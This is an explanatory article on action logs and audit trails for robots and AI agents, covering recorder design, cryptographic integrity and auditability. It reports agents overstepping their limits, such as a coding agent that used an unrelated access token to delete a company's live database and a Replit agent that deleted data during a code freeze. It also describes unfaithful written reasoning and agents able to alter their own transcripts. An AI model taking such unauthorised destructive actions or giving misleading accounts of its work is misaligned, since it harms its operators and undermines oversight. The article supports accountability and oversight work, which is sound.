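# Action logs for AI devices: reconstruction, audit, verification, trust and privacy

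## What it means for a device to record its own actions

An action log is a time-ordered record of what a device did, with the inputs and decisions needed to understand its actions. Aircraft, cars and computer networks have produced such records for decades. Researchers now propose the same for devices run by artificial intelligence (AI): robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. Each device would record everything it does, in a form that reveals any later changes to the log, so that people who were not there can reconstruct and check its behaviour.

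### A deleted database

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access token (a string that works like a password for programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the request took nine seconds to delete the storage volume holding the customers' data.

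What happened is the easy part to establish. Crane published the command, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account of the event for Railway, includes the same one.

It is harder to establish why the deletion happened. When Crane asked the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, then listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model generated the text after the event, in answer to a question. The reply is much better evidence of what the model writes when asked than of what led to the deletion. Log entries from the minutes before, showing which files the agent opened and what text the model produced, would be stronger evidence of the cause.

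Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. But the token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for an engineer's script. Crane wrote that all Railway tokens carry full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed and that this one had the widest scope available, but he conceded that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

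The last question is whether anyone can believe the record. Crane reported that deleting the volume had also deleted its backups, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Railway later restored the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so the screen where a customer would check for them was wrong.

### The parts of a log and the people around it

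*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example to show what a log contains. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. When it sends an email on 4 March, its log gains one entry, which is a record of a single event. The entry contains an identifier (tx-19), the agent's name and version, the account of the user it was working for, the tool it used, the recipient, a short fingerprint of the attachment, the number of the permission that covered the email, and the time.

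Most of that is metadata, or data about the event. The payload is the full content, such as a message, a camera image or a command. Zhao's entry contains the attachment's fingerprint but not the attachment, so a reader of the log can tell that a particular file was sent, and to whom, without learning what was in it.

The recorder is the hardware or software that writes the log. In a robot it may be a separate unit. In a software agent it is usually the harness, the program that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, which are the model's requests for other software to do something. A language model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions such as sending an email or deleting a volume. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the device and normally holds its log. In the April case, the operator was PocketOS. An auditor is anyone who checks the log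 but was not present at the events, such as a regulator, an insurer or an expert acting for an unhappy customer.

An audit trail is an action log that the operator keeps so that someone else can check conduct against a rule. Many software logs are unsuitable for this because engineers designed them for finding bugs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dashboard that captures prompts and tool names but omits approvals and the caller's identity. An engineer could use it to find a fault, but it would not let an auditor establish who had permitted what.

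### Logging, monitoring and the uses of a log

A live monitor, human or automatic, watches a device while it acts and may be able to stop it, whereas a log is for people who examine those actions later. A log would not have saved the PocketOS database, but Railway's change that week, which delays such deletions by 48 hours, might well have saved it. Some engineers therefore argue that blocking bad actions matters more than recording them. Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but answer that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. A single gate can both block and record actions by holding each tool call, deciding whether to allow it, block it or refer it to a person, and logging the decision.

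People use a finished log to reconstruct what happened, to audit whether the device kept a rule, and to verify whether the record is true. A log that serves one of these uses may not serve the others.

Zhao's firm requires a permission for every external email with an attachment. The permission must name the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand on a separate authorisation server. On 6 March the agent emails a file to a press address. Reconstruction shows that a user's account confirmed something in the chat window, the agent sent the message, and the mail gateway delivered it. If the authorisation server's log is complete, the audit finds that the agent broke the rule, because the log contains no matching permission and a click in the agent's own chat window does not count as one. Verification compares records written by different systems. The gateway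 calculated its own fingerprint of the attachment, and it matches the one in the agent's log.

An audit can also be inconclusive. For another of the firm's emails, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao treats that case as undecidable because the permission may have existed.

Some rules are easier to check against a log than others. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. A freeze is among the easiest rules to audit, because any change to the live system during the freeze breaks it. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer is far harder to audit, because someone has to interpret each message.

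People may reconstruct an event without wanting to audit it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes accident investigators as asking what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Aviation keeps that work separate from assigning blame or liability so that staff will speak openly. Definitions of auditability for AI tend to combine reconstruction with verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards.

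### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint in Zhao's example is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes data of any length, from one word to a day of video, and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. We write H(m) for the hash of an entry m. An auditor who noted H(m) in March can recompute the hash from the entry the operator hands over in June. The entry has changed if the hashes differ, and is the same for all practical purposes if they match, because nobody knows a feasible way to find different data with the same hash.

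*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record. This catches accidental damage, such as from a failing memory chip, but offers little protection against deliberate edits, because someone can alter the data so that the checksum still matches. Even a strong cryptographic hash gives no protection if it is stored beside the data and the same person can rewrite both.

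A digital signature also links the data to a signer, who has a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Signing software creates the signature from the secret key and the data, usually by way of the data's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the data and the key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true. If the secret key is stored in the device, the device or whoever controls it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

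### Integrity and completeness

Hashes and signatures make a log tamper-evident, which means that someone may still be able to alter it, but a check can reveal the change. They protect integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them. They do not ensure completeness, meaning that every relevant event has an entry. A log can have perfect integrity and still omit a crucial event, because if the recorder never wrote an entry, there is no hash to check.

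Zhao's firm hands over an agent log in which every signature and hash checks out. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Checking the signatures again would not show which of these happened.

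Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence from completeness. Under international auditing standards, Zhao notes, occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that all events were recorded. Occurrence also differs from integrity, because an entry that was false when written and hasn't been changed since has integrity but fails occurrence.

For a physical device, a log's completeness also depends on what the sensors detect. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her assistance robot fails to call for help. Investigators find in the robot's data that it kept losing its connection to the home's sensor hub and had been asking aloud for help with the connection. They find no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it.

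### Recorders before AI

A familiar precursor is the aircraft's black box. According to Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, the Royal Air Force used that phrase informally for navigational instruments in the late 1940s, and it came to mean the flight data recorder only from the mid-1960s. Flight data recorders were introduced on larger aircraft in 1958. Early ones recorded little more than time, navigation data, the position of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Later models added the condition of components, the environment inside and outside the aircraft, and the autopilot's settings, and those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters.

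Road vehicles later got event data recorders. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. Power grids and other infrastructure also have data loggers. These devices have always had limited storage, so they overwrite their oldest data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues say a flight recorder holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds.

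Computer audit logs developed separately from aircraft recorders, which are built to survive crashes. An audit log must be protected from the people whose actions it records, because some of them would like to change it. The system usually writes the log with privileges that ordinary users lack, so that they cannot stop or alter it. Cryptographers also designed logs that expose tampering even by insiders, work that Zhao traces back to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several later versions, including hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, and the digest chains of cloud providers.

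### What is different about an AI device

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that autonomous agents now take consequential and disputable actions of a kind that once came only from human operators and cloud services. An ordinary program follows steps a programmer wrote, so an investigator who has the code and the inputs can often work out what it did. An agent chooses its next step as it runs. The PocketOS agent's instructions contained no step that read "delete the volume", so nobody could have found the deletion by reading them. Because the harm also tends to come from a sequence of actions, the paper calls for a log that preserves the order of events: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted, and where the command ran.

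The other difference is that the harness that carries out a software agent's actions usually also writes the record of them, whereas pilots do not write the flight recorder's data and bank clerks do not write the bank's audit log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators re-judged a sample of the study's wider findings, but not this one, so it rests on the two models and the quoted code.

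Approvals have the same weakness. Zhao points out that an agent often records the approvals for its own actions. For example, the confirmation for the email to the press address existed only in the log of the agent's interface.

Robots can be better placed to keep an independent record. In the draft standard from Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation. However, the standard also allows the recorder to be a software module alongside the robot's control system. Software agents sometimes leave traces outside their own logs too. The PocketOS deletion had to pass through Railway's systems, so a second company had first-hand knowledge of the command. But the search for the token took place on the user's machine, so the harness would hold the only record of that step unless the operating system was logging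 file access.

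## The case for requiring a complete record

Whether anyone can reconstruct a step like the PocketOS agent's search for a token depends mostly on what the harness's makers and the operator chose to log. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, think robot makers should not have that choice. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2017) wrote that all robots should have one as standard. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he applied this rule to AIs as well. The recorder is called "ethical" because the project considers it irresponsible to deploy social robots without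 one, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*.

The argument has four premises:

1. Robots will have accidents.
2. Investigators cannot find out why a robot caused an accident without data from inside it.
3. Nobody can settle who is responsible for an accident without knowing its causes.
4. The public will not trust robots whose accidents nobody can investigate.

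Evidence could overturn most of this argument, because it depends on how often robots harm people, whether investigators can manage without internal data, and whether recorders increase public trust. The link between causes and responsibility is mainly a matter of law and ethics.

### Accidents and prevention

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues call robot accidents inevitable and expect them to be much more common with social robots, which for them include care robots, driverless cars and smart toys. Industrial robots mostly work behind safety cages, in spaces designed for them, with trained operators, while care robots work in cluttered homes beside untrained people.

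That is a forecast, and the figures for older robots are limited. The US workplace safety regulator's accident records, which go back to 1984, list 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal. A survey of surgical robots found reports of 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures between 2000 and 2013, or about eight per 100,000, though the robot was probably not at fault in all of them. For software agents, the deletions by the PocketOS and Replit agents strongly support the premise.

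An engineer with a limited budget might accept all this and still prefer to spend the money on prevention. A recorder would have done nothing for Rose, the fictional woman whose care robot failed to call for help when she fell. The usual reply is that engineers need investigations to learn what to prevent. Rose's investigators recommended six changes, including adding a backup mobile connection, sending fault alerts to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose, and no longer using disinfectant on the robot, because repeated cleaning had almost certainly damaged its sensors. A designer could have foreseen the need for a backup connection, but the disinfectant problem is probably the kind people discover only after something has gone wrong.

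Investigators also do not have to wait for a serious injury. Staff in the English health service report more than two million safety incidents a year, and only about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. Airlines and hospitals routinely investigate near misses, and a robot's recorder could support the same work. This reply works well for harms that recur, but less well for a harm so large that learning from it comes too late. In that case, a safeguard that blocks the action is more useful than any log.

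### Causes and internal data

Winfield told the Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*, that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened". That seems too strong, even for his own group's example. Rose could tell the investigators that she had climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipped, and the cleaner told them about the disinfectant. They needed the recorder to find the dropped connections and faulty sensor data, which helped to explain why no alarm followed. The narrower premise, that investigators need internal data for what witnesses can't explain, still holds, although an invented case can only illustrate it. Only real investigations can show whether investigators often fail because they lack internal data.

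How much internal data can explain also depends on how the machine makes decisions. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) discuss robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks possible actions against ethical rules, in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, which Winfield co-wrote. They argue that if the recorder stores each step of that reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a machine that follows explicit rules. But they are pessimistic about complex learned systems, which may weigh a million features of their input at once. Any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out almost all of those features. Storing every number inside a neural network would preserve the decision but not make it understandable.

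For a language-model agent, an investigator can expect a good account of what the model received, what text it produced and what the harness did next. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) acknowledge in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that such a trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. To identify causes, accident investigators ask whether the accident would still have happened without each earlier event, and the log provides events to test in this way. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues regard the recorder as a safety mechanism only when it is part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts.

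### Responsibility and blame

A legislature could make operators pay for any harm their robots do, even if nobody knows the cause. That would compensate Rose, but the operator still would not know whether to pursue the robot's maker, the installer of the home hub or the retirement complex that ordered the disinfecting. When the cause is unknown, people can also end up blaming whoever was nearest. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control.

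Fear of liability is a more serious difficulty, because a company that expects opponents to use its log in court has a reason to record less. Aviation avoids this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from questions of blame. Winfield and Jirotka, however, want the recorder to support accountability as well as learning. It is hard for one log to serve both purposes, because keeping it out of court to encourage fuller records would make it of little use in establishing liability.

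Makers' fear of liability is probably the best argument for requiring recorders by law, since a maker could then no longer avoid awkward evidence by leaving the recorder out. The law would also have to specify what the recorder stores, or a reluctant maker could comply with one that stores very little. Some makers might come to welcome the rule. Data helped Rose's investigators conclude that the robot had not caused her fall, and a maker facing a false accusation would want the same kind of evidence.

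### Public trust

Winfield and Jirotka think that robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency that a recorder provides. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly predicts that consumers are unlikely to hand consequential tasks to software agents that nobody can observe. So far, people have adopted agents quickly anyway. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, but also that doubts about reliability and security are holding organisations back. This evidence is mixed, and people may also use a product that they do not much trust.

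Aviation is the usual example of a trusted industry. Webb and colleagues credit its safety procedures, which centre on the flight recorder, with helping to build that trust, but add that such procedures cannot guarantee it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators examined the crash, yet some people there responded to the death by attacking self-driving cars. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that openness to investigation is not enough to create trust. Surveys and experiments could test whether it is necessary.

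### From accidents to audits

The 2017 recorder was meant for accident investigators. Other researchers have since asked for records that would let outsiders check a company's conduct even when there has been no accident.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, presents audit trails as one of several ways to make AI developers' claims checkable. A developer might claim that it tested a system thoroughly before release, but outsiders can't check this without a log of the testing. The trail could cover design and testing as well as operation. The paper pointed out that industries such as nuclear power already had standards defining the trails an auditor needs, while AI had none. It asked standards bodies to write such standards for safety-critical uses of AI and to publish them free of charge.

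*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers harms that AI agents might cause without an obvious moment of impact. It describes a hypothetical agent that a company asks to keep finding and hiring the best long-term staff. The agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then assesses the people it hired. If it is biased, the pattern might show up only when someone compares many companies over a long period. Governments and the public would therefore need "visibility", which the paper defines as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Activity logs are one source of this information, alongside identifiers that mark an action as an agent's and real-time monitoring. The paper presents these measures as options and does not call for immediate adoption.

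Ojewale and colleagues extended the record to the people around the model. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint reaches the bank's risk team months after the launch. The team needs to know which version of the model was live, which instructions it was running with, and who had approved the deployment. So their trail includes human decisions:

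- approvals, such as permission to put a model into use;
- waivers, which allow a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose;
- attestations, which are formal statements that, for example, the evaluation was complete.

An aircraft's flight recorder has no equivalent of these entries, and air accident investigators get such information from company documents and interviews. A bank's investigators could try to do the same, but Ojewale and colleagues say that in many current deployments the information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads, which makes a coherent timeline difficult to assemble. They concede that even with the trail, the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why this customer received bad advice.

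By 2026 the idea had broad support. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes two layers: detailed logs for the operator and a simpler ledger where users can check what an agent did for them. It also warns that logs holding users' inputs and tool call details become targets for attackers.

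### Unread logs, cost and trade secrets

Most log entries will go unread. Ojewale and colleagues expect long-running systems to generate millions of records, and Chan and colleagues note that more detailed logs take more expertise to analyse. This hardly matters for accident investigation, because nobody needs the log until there is an accident, but it matters a great deal for slow harms like biased hiring, where someone has to look for a problem without an incident to prompt them. Software can filter the entries and flag anomalies, but only if someone has an idea of what an anomaly would look like. The possibility of an audit might make operators more careful, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to test this.

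Cost is a weaker objection for software than for robots. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library that developers can attach to a common training tool with a few lines of code, which is good evidence that such a log is easy to install. Storage and review are separate expenses that grow with the level of detail. For physical devices, the cost also depends on how many kinds of device the rule covers. McKendrick, in *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?*, relays the case for including recreational drones, robot mowers and medical devices that use AI. Mowers presumably kill fewer people than cars do, and a recorder raises their price by a larger percentage.

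Trade secrets are more of an obstacle to reading a log than to keeping one. Charisi and colleagues expect some manufacturers to treat the way a robot reaches ethical decisions as proprietary. An article on Robohub describes a hypothetical case in which a driverless car kills a teenage cyclist. The car has almost certainly logged the moments before the crash, but it is unclear whether the police can get the data, or understand it if they do. According to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, investigators of real fatal crashes of automated cars have needed the manufacturer's help to get essential data out of its proprietary logger.

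Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial solution for companies that supply parts of the same system. Each company would keep its full log private and publish a signed reference to each relevant entry, with hashes and a few harmless details such as the model's version. An auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed. The auditor would still not know what the entry contains, so someone would need legal authority to demand the rest of the entry.

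### How much to record

"Complete" can mean several things, and the case for a record differs with the amount it covers.

| What the device records | Suits | Tends to miss | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last minutes before an accident | Crashes and other sudden events | Harm that people notice late | Low, because new data overwrite old |
| Consequential actions | Checking permissions and tracing who did what | Small steps that led to a large one | Deciding in advance what counts |
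| Everything | Slow harms and unexpected causes | Events the recorder cannot detect | Storage, review and loss of privacy |

Winfield and Jirotka's premises alone support only a detailed recorder that keeps data for a short time. They concern accidents, and data from a limited period before an accident is often enough to investigate it. But that period can be too short. A car's recorder keeps so little data that something has to stop it from overwriting the record of a crash. Rose's robot missed her fall, so nothing would have triggered it to save its data. Her investigators had 24 hours of data, so they could see that the connection had been failing on and off for a day.

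Recording only consequential actions can leave out steps that matter to an investigation, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Chan and colleagues allow for logs that include only actions above some level of significance. Purchases and transfers of sensitive data would be obvious candidates. In the PocketOS case, any reasonable threshold would have caught the deletion. But it might well have missed the step an investigator would most want to see, when the agent opened an unrelated file and found a token there, because agents open files all the time.

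The argument for recording everything assumes that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which steps will matter. This seems true of agents that choose their own route through a task, but less true of a machine with a narrow, well-understood job. Even advocates of full recording would not keep every detail. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues would sample and compress a robot's camera images, for example. Chan and colleagues would match the detail to the risk, so a regulator might demand a full record of an agent's behaviour in a dangerous setting and only summaries elsewhere.

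How long to keep a record is a separate decision from how detailed to make it. A flight recorder holds great detail for about a day, while a bank may keep one line per payment for years. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs should outlast the agent that produced them, since its effects may appear only after it has stopped running, or a user may have started another agent to continue its work. One compromise would be to record everything, keep it for a few weeks, and then retain only the consequential actions unless something has gone wrong. That would have been enough for PocketOS, where the loss was discovered within days. It would help much less with the hiring agent, because the details of its early decisions would be gone by the time anyone suspected bias.

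## What the recorder captures and where it sits

Winfield and colleagues' 2022 draft standard for social robots specifies what a recorder stores, down to the length of each field, but leaves most of the useful fields to the maker's discretion.

### A robot's recorder

The draft has three types of record. A single meta data record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for a responsible person. A single "data data" record gives the number of records in the store, the dates of the oldest and newest, and where the next one will go. The rest are robot data records, which contain what the robot sensed, decided and did.

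Every robot data record must include its own size, the date and time on the recorder's clock, the time on the robot's clock (in case the two disagree) and a checksum. The other fields are optional:

- the position the controller demanded of each motor, and the position the motor reached;
- sensor readings and the battery level;
- sound clips and camera images;
- the user's commands and the robot's replies;
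- the state of the WiFi connection;
- a decision code, with a reason.

Recording both demanded and actual positions helps locate a fault. If the controller sent a stop command and the wheel kept turning, the fault is probably mechanical. If the controller sent no stop command, the investigator should look at the software.

A maker could comply with the draft, however, by storing little more than two clock readings every few seconds. The draft needs some flexibility, because a robot without a camera has no images to store, but it could have required data from every sensor a robot does have.

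The decision field can also be hard to interpret, because makers and operators choose their own codes and may leave the reason blank. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot stores code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" as it turns left. If the reason were blank, an investigator would need the maker's list to know what 0020 means. Winfield's earlier sketch on Robohub also had a place for a number, so an entry could read "turn left, 40 degrees, avoid obstacle right". The 2022 draft has no separate place for the 40 degrees.

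By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds. It records user commands as they happen. A collision can begin and end between two readings, so faster robots would need shorter intervals.

When the store is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first. The draft makes no exception for accidents, so someone has to copy the data or switch off the recorder in time. The checksum on each record is non-cryptographic, so it detects accidental corruption but not tampering.

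Winfield and colleagues also suggest that a robot could use its record to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that the robot's control system would then have to read the recorder, which would break their rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. A designer could avoid this conflict by giving the robot a separate memory of its recent decisions, but the robot's answer might then differ from the official record, and an investigator would want to know about any difference.

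### An agent's recorder

A tool call is a software agent's nearest equivalent to a decision code. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes eight fields for each action. The last column of the table applies them to the PocketOS deletion.

| Field | What it contains | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | A request to delete a storage volume |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Any check on the request before it left the user's machine |
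| Human approval | Who approved, what request they saw, and when | No approval |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The request to Railway |
| Effects | The result, change or error | Railway's response |
| Context provenance | The material the agent drew on, with hashes, and the environment it acted in | The unrelated file containing the token |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, its tools and its add-ons | The version of Cursor and its tools |
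| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority | Empty, if no other agent took part |

The recorder needs separate fields for the call the model proposed and the call that was executed, because software between the model and the tool can change a call. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system that can remove an access key from a call's arguments before sending the call. If a modified call did harm, comparing the two fields would show whether the model had proposed the harmful part or other software had introduced it.

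At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging, but the volume held live data. If the recorder had copied the environment entry from the agent's settings, it would have logged "staging", the same mistake the agent made.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested this by planting a failure in a synthetic log and asking which event showed a particular guardrail, or automatic safety check, at work. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a query on the policy field returned only the right event. When the question was whether another agent had delegated the destructive action, text search returned 13 events, again with one right, and the structured query again returned only the right one.

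The design of the test explains part of that gap. The text search looked for any mention of a guardrail, whereas the structured query named the rule, so a more specific text search might have done better. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, ran each scenario once, and compared their system with plain logging instead of a mature audit product. The delegation result is more persuasive because answering that question requires following a link from one event to another, which a keyword search cannot do.

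Logs for agents that run for hours or days need additional fields. These agents' harnesses periodically condense a long conversation into a summary, which could omit an instruction such as "never touch the live database". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the list of constraints before and after each condensation, so that an investigator can see when one disappeared. It also recommends labeling every piece of text entering the model's prompt with its source, which helps distinguish a user's instruction from one hidden in a web page.

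### One missing field

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to what the log must contain. They identify five dimensions of auditability:

- action recoverability: can the auditor tell what the agent did?
- lifecycle coverage: does the log include the surrounding phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers?
- policy checkability: does it contain enough to decide whether the agent kept a rule?
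- responsibility attribution: can the auditor trace an action back through tools and other agents to whoever started the task?
- evidence integrity: what protects the log from later changes?

A log can include an action without recording enough to reconstruct it, so coverage and fidelity are measured separately. The coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. For the actions that do appear, record fidelity is the average share of the fields needed for reconstruction that the log preserves.

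Suppose an agent makes ten database queries, and reconstructing each one requires four fields: the database, the account, the query and the result. A log that records only the database each time has a coverage rate of 10/10 = 1 but a fidelity of 1/4 = 0.25, and an auditor can't tell from it what the agent looked up. A log that records all four fields for five queries and omits the other five has a coverage rate of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1. An operator could raise the fidelity score by dropping badly recorded entries, so neither score is very informative without the other.

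Whether a policy can be checked depends on which fields the log has. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking such a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to decide. They prove that if any field needed to decide the rule is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, because a decision requires the relevant entries, taken together, to supply all the needed fields.

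Their running example is a company agent that reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient complains that it disclosed information it should not have. Suppose company rules require a person to approve such emails, so F contains the sending, its time, and the approval with its time. The log has the database query, the full text of the email and the time of sending, but its format has no place for approvals. At least three histories fit this log:

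1. An employee read the email and approved it.
2. Nobody asked for approval.
3. An employee rejected a first draft, and the agent changed the wording and sent it without asking again.

The first complies with the rule and the other two break it. Logging more events in the same format would not help the auditor tell the three apart. No one can fill in the missing field later from the log alone, although the auditor could still ask the employee.

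An approval field would show whether anyone approved an action, provided the recorder always filled it in and wrote "none" when there was no approval. An empty field could mean either that nobody approved or that the recorder failed to store the approval. The approval also has to identify the exact draft, or an approval of one version could appear to cover a later one. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a cryptographic signature that links the approver to the specific action.

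The proposition is a little too strong for rules with several conditions. If a rule allows only approved emails to company addresses, an email to an outside address breaks it whether or not anyone approved it, so the auditor can find the violation without the approval field. But to find that the agent complied, the auditor needs every field, and operators will usually want to show compliance.

Nian and colleagues surveyed existing approaches and found none that covered all five dimensions. They acknowledge that their supporting measurements come from their own tools and that they have not fully audited any deployed system. The proposition doesn't depend on those measurements, since it follows from the definitions. It gives designers a practical order of work, which is to write down the rules, list the fields each rule needs, and then build the recorder.

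### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Unlike the PocketOS agent's "confession", this text is written before the harm and before anyone asks for an explanation. If the model had written "this volume belongs to staging" just before the deletion, investigators would have had good reason to search its input for whatever suggested that.

A model's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in a question and, if the model uses the hint to answer, checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time. That figure describes older models, and answering a test question with a hint is quite different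 from doing a long software task.

Written reasoning may be more faithful in long tasks. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and an agent tracing a bug through twenty files probably needs its notes. But the paper also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on its answer. An investigator who sees only the text would struggle to tell faithful reasoning from performative reasoning.

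One way to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to compare it with the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds systematic differences between the internal states that accompany faithful and unfaithful reasoning, though both follow a similar overall path. On a set of test questions, the written and internal versions were more alike when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end. This check requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet generally lacks.

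Some designs exclude the model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it, because reasoning text varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The variation seems manageable, since a recorder can store text in any form. But an operator can't resolve the contractual problem alone, and reasoning about a customer's complaint may well repeat the customer's private details.

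The model's reasoning text is more useful for accident investigation than for audit. An auditor checking whether someone approved an email has little use for it. An investigator can use it for leads and test them against the other entries, though a factor the text never mentions may still have mattered. Where the harness feeds earlier reasoning back to the model, the text is also part of the input to the next step, so leaving it out makes the record of inputs incomplete. Storing the text as a separate payload with tighter access is a reasonable compromise, so that the rest of the log remains usable without it.

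### Where the recorder sits

Which of these fields a recorder can fill in depends on where it sits.

| Position | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's code | Every argument of a tool call, and the tool's definition | Anything the program does outside the tools that developers have connected to the recorder |
| In the harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and approvals | What a command does once it is running |
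| At a tool gateway or network proxy | Calls as they were sent | Calls that take another route, and often the conversation behind a call |
| In the operating system | Programs started and files opened | The purpose of an action, unless the recorder also reads the model's traffic |

The harness is the natural place to start, because it already handles most of the information. A recorder can subscribe to the events the harness emits or read the transcript it keeps. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) used both methods, collecting files from some harnesses after the run and recording actions in others as they happened. Collecting files later is convenient but gives an agent time to change them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's transcript is commonly stored in files that its tools can modify. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore keeps the log store and the signing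 key out of reach of the agent's tools.

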